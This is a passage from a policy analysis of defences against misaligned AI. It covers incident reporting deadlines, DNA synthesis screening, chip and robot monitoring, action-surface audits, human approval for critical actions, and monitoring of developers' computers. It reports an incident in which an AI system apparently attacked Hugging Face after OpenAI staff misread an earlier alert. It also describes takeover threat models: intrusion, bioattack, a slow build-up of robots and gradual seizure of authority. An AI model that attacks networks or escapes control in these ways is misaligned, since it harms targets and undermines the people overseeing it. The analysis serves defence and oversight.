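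In both states, the reporting deadline runs from when the company discovers an incident, so any delay in discovery also delays the report. If an intrusion lasted three days, a report filed at a 15-day deadline would arrive long after the damage, and one filed at a 72-hour deadline would arrive, at best, as the attack finished.

A report about an early sign could be much more useful. If OpenAI had reported the alert of 27 June, California's deadline would have fallen on 12 July, three days after the attack on Hugging Face began. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, nine days before the attack. But the alert might not have counted as a critical safety incident under either law, since nobody outside the company had been harmed yet. The officials who received the report would also have needed the expertise to see what the company's staff had missed, and the power to act on it within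 nine days.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). An evaluation could reveal a dangerous model months before it did any harm, so these powers may help against runaway AI research or a slow build-up of robots. They are poorly suited to intrusions, because a model taken off the European market can still run inside its developer's data centre, and a fine on the developer wouldn't deter a misaligned system.

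According to Sabin, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the last week of August, about six and a half weeks after the July attack began. An investigation that slow can establish what happened and push companies to prepare better for the next incident, but to stop an attack in progress, governments have to rely on the developer, the target and whoever runs the network.

### How much does DNA screening cover?

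Most laboratories that need synthetic DNA order it from specialist companies, which makes those companies a chokepoint. *Screening* means checking whether an order contains genetic material linked to dangerous organisms or toxins, and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it. The timing rule is easy to satisfy here because the supplier can check every order and make the customer wait for the result, so even a slow check finishes before the DNA is shipped.

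In the United States, screening used to be largely voluntary. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy with penalties behind it, 15 months after the deadline in the president's order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main rules:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers.
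- Certified suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more units of DNA, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution.

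The policy takes effect in stages and won't be fully in force until October 2027. Its largest gap is that it doesn't cover laboratories, companies or individuals that receive no federal money. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Bills in both houses of Congress could extend screening to the whole market.

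*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese report on the policy, quotes experts who point to other gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy applies only in the United States and covers only new benchtop machines, not the many already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls mandatory screening real progress but doubts that the US standards agency will get enough money to complete its required tests of the screening systems in time.

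Other countries could fill some of these gaps. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, discusses similar efforts in the UK, the EU and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep selling to American customers. The biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad et al., 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Even if the industry met that target, up to a fifth of companies might not screen.

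Where screening applies, it is therefore quick enough for both pathogen scenarios, but too few buyers have to go through it. Screening also depends on screeners knowing what a dangerous sequence looks like, which is harder to ensure for a new organism than for a known one. The policy requires a review at least every four years, which is a long time in a field where AI-designed proteins went from rarely to often working within a few years. Gronvall regards screening as one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help however an outbreak started.

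### Who could watch factories, chips and delegated decisions?

Chips are the easiest part of an industrial build-up to track, since few factories can make the most advanced ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares them to uranium and proposes that governments monitor shipments, keep inventories, confirm that owners have retired old chips, and use security features that report a chip's location. The paper's main concern is smuggling to terrorists and hostile states, but the same records could also reveal an undeclared data centre.

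Chip factories take years to build, so even a count every three months would be frequent enough to track them. But an inventory can't show what the chips are doing. If a misaligned system already runs on its developer's chips, all of them could still be in their recorded locations.

Robots are harder to count. Published totals for humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 differ by nearly a factor of two, which equals about five months of growth at the recent doubling time of six months. This gap hardly matters yet, but governments would need better figures before robots could do most factory work. Electricity use might help, since a large factory or data centre needs a grid connection long before it opens.

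AI's gradual takeover of authority is slow enough for annual checks to detect, but monitoring could still fail because the response is also slow. In the disability benefits example, if the ministry needed five years to train enough human assessors to take the decisions back, yearly checks would work only if the first visible sign appeared more than six years before the loss became irreversible. A useful check would therefore measure whether people could still do the work, as well as how much of it AI does.

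Luuk recommends that governments require *action-surface audits* of AI systems with access to infrastructure. Such an audit lists everything a system can do, including things it has never done. An audit of a system that manages a power station might reveal, for example, that software meant only to recommend settings can also change them. The owner can then remove the unnecessary permission before anything goes wrong, without first deciding whether the AI is misaligned.

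### Should someone have to approve critical actions?

Luuk mainly advises making certain actions impossible without separate approval. An AI could ask to open a dam's gates or move a large sum of money, but the action would go ahead only after a person had confirmed it through a different channel or turned a physical key. The most dangerous actions would need two people to agree. Luuk calls this putting "physics in the loop", because it reintroduces a slow physical step into a process that would otherwise run at the speed of software.

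Approval steps give defenders more time to respond. Suppose an attack takes three days, and defenders check for attacks every hour but need four days to respond. They will be too late. If the last step also requires a two-day wait for approval, the attack takes five days and they have time to stop it. The person reviewing the request can also stop that step immediately by refusing it, even if nobody has noticed the rest of the attack.

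Luuk accepts that this protection doesn't help where an AI can reach a dangerous system and use it before anyone reacts, as might happen with automatic payments or cloud computing controls. Those systems need an approval step in place beforehand. Luuk also considers the claim that every complex system has a flaw that a superintelligence would find, which would mean that restricting control eventually fails and only alignment can protect people. Luuk replies that the AI would also have to gather the necessary information, gain access and act before anyone stopped it, and that how hard this is depends on the system.

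How much human approval slows an agent down depends on how many actions need it. If an agent took 1,000 actions a day and a person spent ten minutes checking each, the checks would occupy about 21 people full time. If only five of those actions were critical, one person could check them in under an hour. Even a few checks can be too slow in some jobs, such as running a power grid, where operators sometimes have seconds to prevent a blackout. They would have to authorise emergency responses in advance and require slow approvals only for actions that are never urgent.

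Luuk expects commercial pressure to work against approvals, since customers want agents that can do more and businesses have a reason to remove steps that slow them down. DNA suppliers have already faced this problem. According to NTI, the preamble to the new US policy acknowledges that responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip safeguards. A company that requires approvals sees the delays every day but may never learn which disaster an approval prevented. The person giving approval may also stop reading the requests after several hundred harmless ones. Luuk therefore wants governments to require separate, hardware-backed approvals for the most critical actions, which would at least delay every competitor equally.

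An alternative is to limit how intelligent AI systems become. Luuk objects that if AI improves very quickly, nobody will be able to hold back a running system in time, and if it improves slowly, people will have time to restrict what it controls and its access to dangerous knowledge instead. The second half of this argument is weaker, because a government could impose both kinds of limits.

### Developers' computers or physical chokepoints?

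One reason to monitor developers' computers first is that a misaligned system starts there, whatever it does next. One monitoring system could in principle catch early planning for an intrusion, a biological attack or a slow build-up of robots. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so there are few places to watch. In the fastest scenarios, there may be no later chance to catch the system, because it could do the damage before any supplier or inspector became involved.

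The case for physical chokepoints is that they work even when people misread a system's intentions. A monitor has to decide whether an agent is attacking a network or taking a test, and OpenAI's staff decided wrongly in June despite having the evidence. A DNA supplier can refuse a dangerous order without knowing whether the customer is a terrorist, a deceived laboratory worker or an AI. Chokepoints also cover models nobody is monitoring, such as stolen copies or models anyone can download. And they don't leave the decision about whether to ignore a warning to the developer, which has a financial interest in continuing.

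Monitoring developers' computers is more urgent now. The fastest scenarios leave only hours or days to respond, current models can already carry out their opening steps, and neither a DNA supplier nor a factory inspector would see them. Over the next few months, developers would probably do best to monitor all training and testing as closely as ordinary work, keep people on call with the authority to stop it, and let outsiders check regularly.

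Physical safeguards take longer to set up, so governments can't wait for developers to finish before starting on them. OpenAI extended its monitoring within about three months of the July attack. The US screening policy came 15 months late and needs most of another year to take full effect, even though it covers only part of the market. The most urgent physical safeguard is separate approval for existing weapons and infrastructure, because an AI that reached those systems wouldn't need to order DNA or build robots.
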